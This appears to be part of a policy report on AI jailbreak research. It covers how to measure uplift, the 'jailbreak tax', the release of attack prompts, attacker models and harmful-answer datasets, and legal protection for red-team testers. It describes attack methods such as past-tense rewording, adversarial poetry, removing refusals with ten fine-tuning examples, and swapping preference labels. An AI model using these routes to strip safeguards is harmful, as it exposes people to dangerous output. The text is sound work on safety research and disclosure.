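Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the difference between what someone can do with AI and without it, and assesses it by speed, scale and depth. GAO's claim about hours instead of weeks concerns speed. By Anthropic's standard, a chatbot that repeats the first page of search results gives almost no uplift, even if a judge marks the answer as harmful. One that answers follow-up questions, corrects mistakes and fits the information into a plan may give a lot, even if every fact in the plan is public.

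Anyone can write an insult, and models without safety training will write any number of them, as Corbo and colleagues' rewriter did. A prompt that draws abuse from a particular company's chatbot is therefore more useful for embarrassing the company or exposing its customers to the abuse than for obtaining it. Instructions, unlike abuse, must be accurate to do harm, so a jailbreak that elicits them can be less useful than it seems.

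StrongREJECT, the scoring guide that Nguyen and colleagues used, came out of this concern. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote it after noticing that published success rates often counted empty or useless answers. To test whether the jailbreaks themselves also made answers worse, they applied them to Dolphin, a model that already answers nearly anything. Because Dolphin rarely refuses, any drop in quality had to come from the altered prompt. Many of the jailbreaks did lower the quality. The group saw a similar effect when they applied jailbreaks to ordinary exam questions for GPT-4o, and the attacks that were best at getting past refusals tended to lower quality more.

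Nikolić and colleagues (2025) gave the loss a name and a formula in *The Jailbreak Tax*. They needed forbidden questions with answers that a program could check, so they trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics, and then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. The tax is

tax = (accuracy without the restriction − accuracy under the jailbreak) / accuracy without the restriction

The accuracy under the jailbreak excludes refusals, so the formula measures only the quality of the answers the model gives. If a model normally solves 80% of the problems but only 60% of those it answers under attack, the tax is 25%.

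The tax varied widely between attacks with similar success rates. Some barely reduced accuracy, while the worst cut it by 92%. An attack with a high success rate can therefore produce few correct answers. An attack that gets an answer 90% of the time with 30% accuracy yields a correct answer to 27% of requests. One that gets an answer only 40% of the time, but with 75% accuracy, yields a correct answer to 30%. An attacker who lacks the expertise to solve the problem may not notice which answers are wrong.

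Mathematics is only a stand-in, since an odd prompt can easily disrupt the long chains of reasoning it depends on but might not stop a model from recalling a fact.

Relying on the tax as a safeguard for newer models would be unwise, even though larger models did not have a consistently lower tax in Nikolić and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 4's losses on science questions under the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested correspond to taxes of 57% and 34%, but both disguises force the model to decode something while it works. A false pretext in plain English, like those in the GAO tests, leaves the technical question readable and has no obvious reason to reduce accuracy much. A more capable model may also have less trouble with the decoding. Even if the percentage stayed the same, a capable model that lost a third of its accuracy could still be more useful than an older model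 that lost none.

Filters can lead attackers to ask for something less useful, as Anthropic believes its own filters did. A smarter model doesn't make up for that loss.

### Prompts, attackers and answers

Research on these attacks produces three things that somebody else could misuse, and each carries a different risk.

Prompts are the part of the attack data most obviously open to misuse, because a working prompt takes no skill to use. But each prompt works only on certain models, and developers can train against it. The prewritten prompts in GAO's tests failed on every platform.

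An attacker model is more dangerous than a fixed set of prompts because it can write new ones when the old ones stop working. Withholding the model gives more protection the harder it is to build another. The generators built by Hong and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues are small and their methods are public, so others could build similar ones. GPT-Red's training, however, took so much computing power that very few others could reproduce it.

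The third is the collection of harmful answers, which may contain dangerous information and can also serve as training data. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it on harmful requests paired with these answers instead of refusals. Data for preference training is even easier to reverse because it already contains both responses. If someone swaps the two labels, the same program trains the model to prefer the harmful answers.

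*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, for less than 20 cents. A company can screen the examples submitted to its fine-tuning service, but not those people use to fine-tune a model they have downloaded. Needing so few examples also weakens the case for restricting access to large collections of them, because an attacker can write ten. Large collections matter more for the information they contain and for training a model to be harmful across many subjects.

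WildJailbreak carries less of this risk than its size suggests. Its harmful requests come with refusals, so anyone who wanted to train a model to comply with them would first need another model to write the answers. BeaverTails includes harmful answers, labelled as such, because a guard model needs both harmful and harmless examples. A guard model can also be used to train a model that writes attacks, as when one supplied the reward for the prompt generators.

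### What the projects released

| Project | Public | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense attack | Method, code and reworded requests | Nothing comparable |
| WildJailbreak | Prompts and responses, for users who accept the terms of use | Nothing comparable |
| ToxSearch | Method | Prompts, available for research under controlled access |
| Adversarial poetry | Method and a harmless sample poem | The 20 hand-written poems |
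| GPT-Red | Training method and some sample attacks | The attacker model |
| GAO tests | Scenarios and summaries of the results | Prompts, technical details and platform names |

The conditions on WildJailbreak mainly deter careless use and leave a record of who requested the data. They can't stop a person who lies on the form or gets a copy from someone else. Controlled access is stronger if somebody reviews the applications, but the reviewer has the same difficulty as the chatbot in judging a stated purpose.

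Withholding the poems protects less than it may appear to, because Bisconti and colleagues described the technique and later published an instruction for converting prompts into verse. The hand-written poems succeeded more often, so withholding them still keeps the most effective examples from attackers. The past-tense attack cannot be partly withheld in this way, because a one-sentence description is enough to use it.

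### For and against release

The best argument for releasing attack data is that published success rates are often wrong. Nguyen and colleagues could show how misleading the translation attack's score was because they could run the attack themselves. Nobody outside the poetry group can check the hand-written poems' score this way. Outsiders can't check GAO's results either, though the agency shared its findings with the companies on request.

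Releasing attack data also helps smaller developers protect their models. GAO wrote in an earlier overview, *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse and that safeguards need continuous development and significant resources. A large company can pay hundreds of attackers or train a model like GPT-Red. The Allen Institute for AI used WildJailbreak to train Tülu 3, and a university group or small company could download the same data at little or no cost and train its own model on it. If every collection were private, the systems with the weakest safeguards would remain vulnerable.

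Those who favour restriction reply that the same download gives attackers ready-made reworded prompts to try on those systems. Fixing a model is also slow, and copies that people have already downloaded stay unfixed unless each user installs a new version.

GAO's experience supports both sides to some extent. The published prompts no longer worked against the leading platforms, which suggests that releasing prompts does limited harm there. But the investigators then succeeded with techniques that GAO calls common. Publishing the general method may therefore matter more than publishing the prompts, and the methods are what researchers most need to share. The old prompts presumably work as well as ever on a downloaded model from 2024.

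Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the maker first and publish after a fixed delay, so that users have time to install a fix. The delay works less well for language models because there may be no complete fix. Andriushchenko and Flammarion published the past-tense attack in 2024, and two years later Xu, Ying and colleagues found that it still often worked on GPT-5, though the judge they used was lenient. This result also counts against the hope that publicity alone forces companies to fix flaws.

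A reasonable rule would treat prompts, attacker models and harmful answers differently. Methods and harmless examples can be public, since reviewers need them and attackers can often guess them. Developers could receive prompts that still work immediately, and other researchers could apply for access, with a set date for reconsidering the restriction. The case for publishing a strong attacker model or detailed answers about weapons is much weaker. Researchers replicating a study need the scores and a way to audit them, but an auditor can read the answers without their being published. GPT-Red is the hard case for this rule, because other developers can't test their models against it while OpenAI keeps it internal. OpenAI could partly meet that need by running GPT-Red for them and returning only the results.

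### Protection for testers

GAO could run its tests covertly because it is a government agency. A private researcher who did the same would probably break a chatbot's terms of use and might lose their account. One of the four companies suspended GAO's account after the tests, and two others deleted parts of the chat history, as Brinsa recounts. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

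Testers have some legal protection in the United States. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and it was written for security flaws. A way to make a chatbot produce racist abuse may not count as one. In 2024 the US Copyright Office turned down a request to exempt AI red-teaming from the ban on circumventing technical locks, partly because it thought testers were hindered by companies' control of accounts and not by the ban.

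Researchers have therefore mostly asked the companies for promises. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed two in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under the first, a company would not sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. Under the second, it would also not suspend their accounts, or would at least give them a fair appeal. The second is harder to keep because a misuser can claim to be a researcher, and the company would have to tell them apart. Longpre and colleagues suggested leaving that decision to independent bodies such as universities. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs rewards programmes for people who report software flaws, published a standard promise for AI testing that binds only the companies that choose to adopt it.

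Penn Today reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had ordered Anthropic to withdraw its models Fable and Mythos over concerns that people could get them to reveal security flaws in software. If a jailbreak can get a product withdrawn, its maker has more reason to fix the fault, but also more reason to keep outsiders from finding and publishing it. Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has announced that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks and ways to improve safety.

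Researchers need somewhere to send their results as well as a safe way to test. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later proposal by Longpre and colleagues, calls for standard flaw reports that record the system and version, how to reproduce the fault and who could be harmed. Each developer would run a programme to receive reports of flaws, not only security bugs. A shared centre would pass on reports that concern several companies, because one wording may work on many models and the person who finds it cannot practically contact every developer. A useful report of a paraphrase attack would also need the original request, the number of attempts and the result of sending the plain wording the same number of times.
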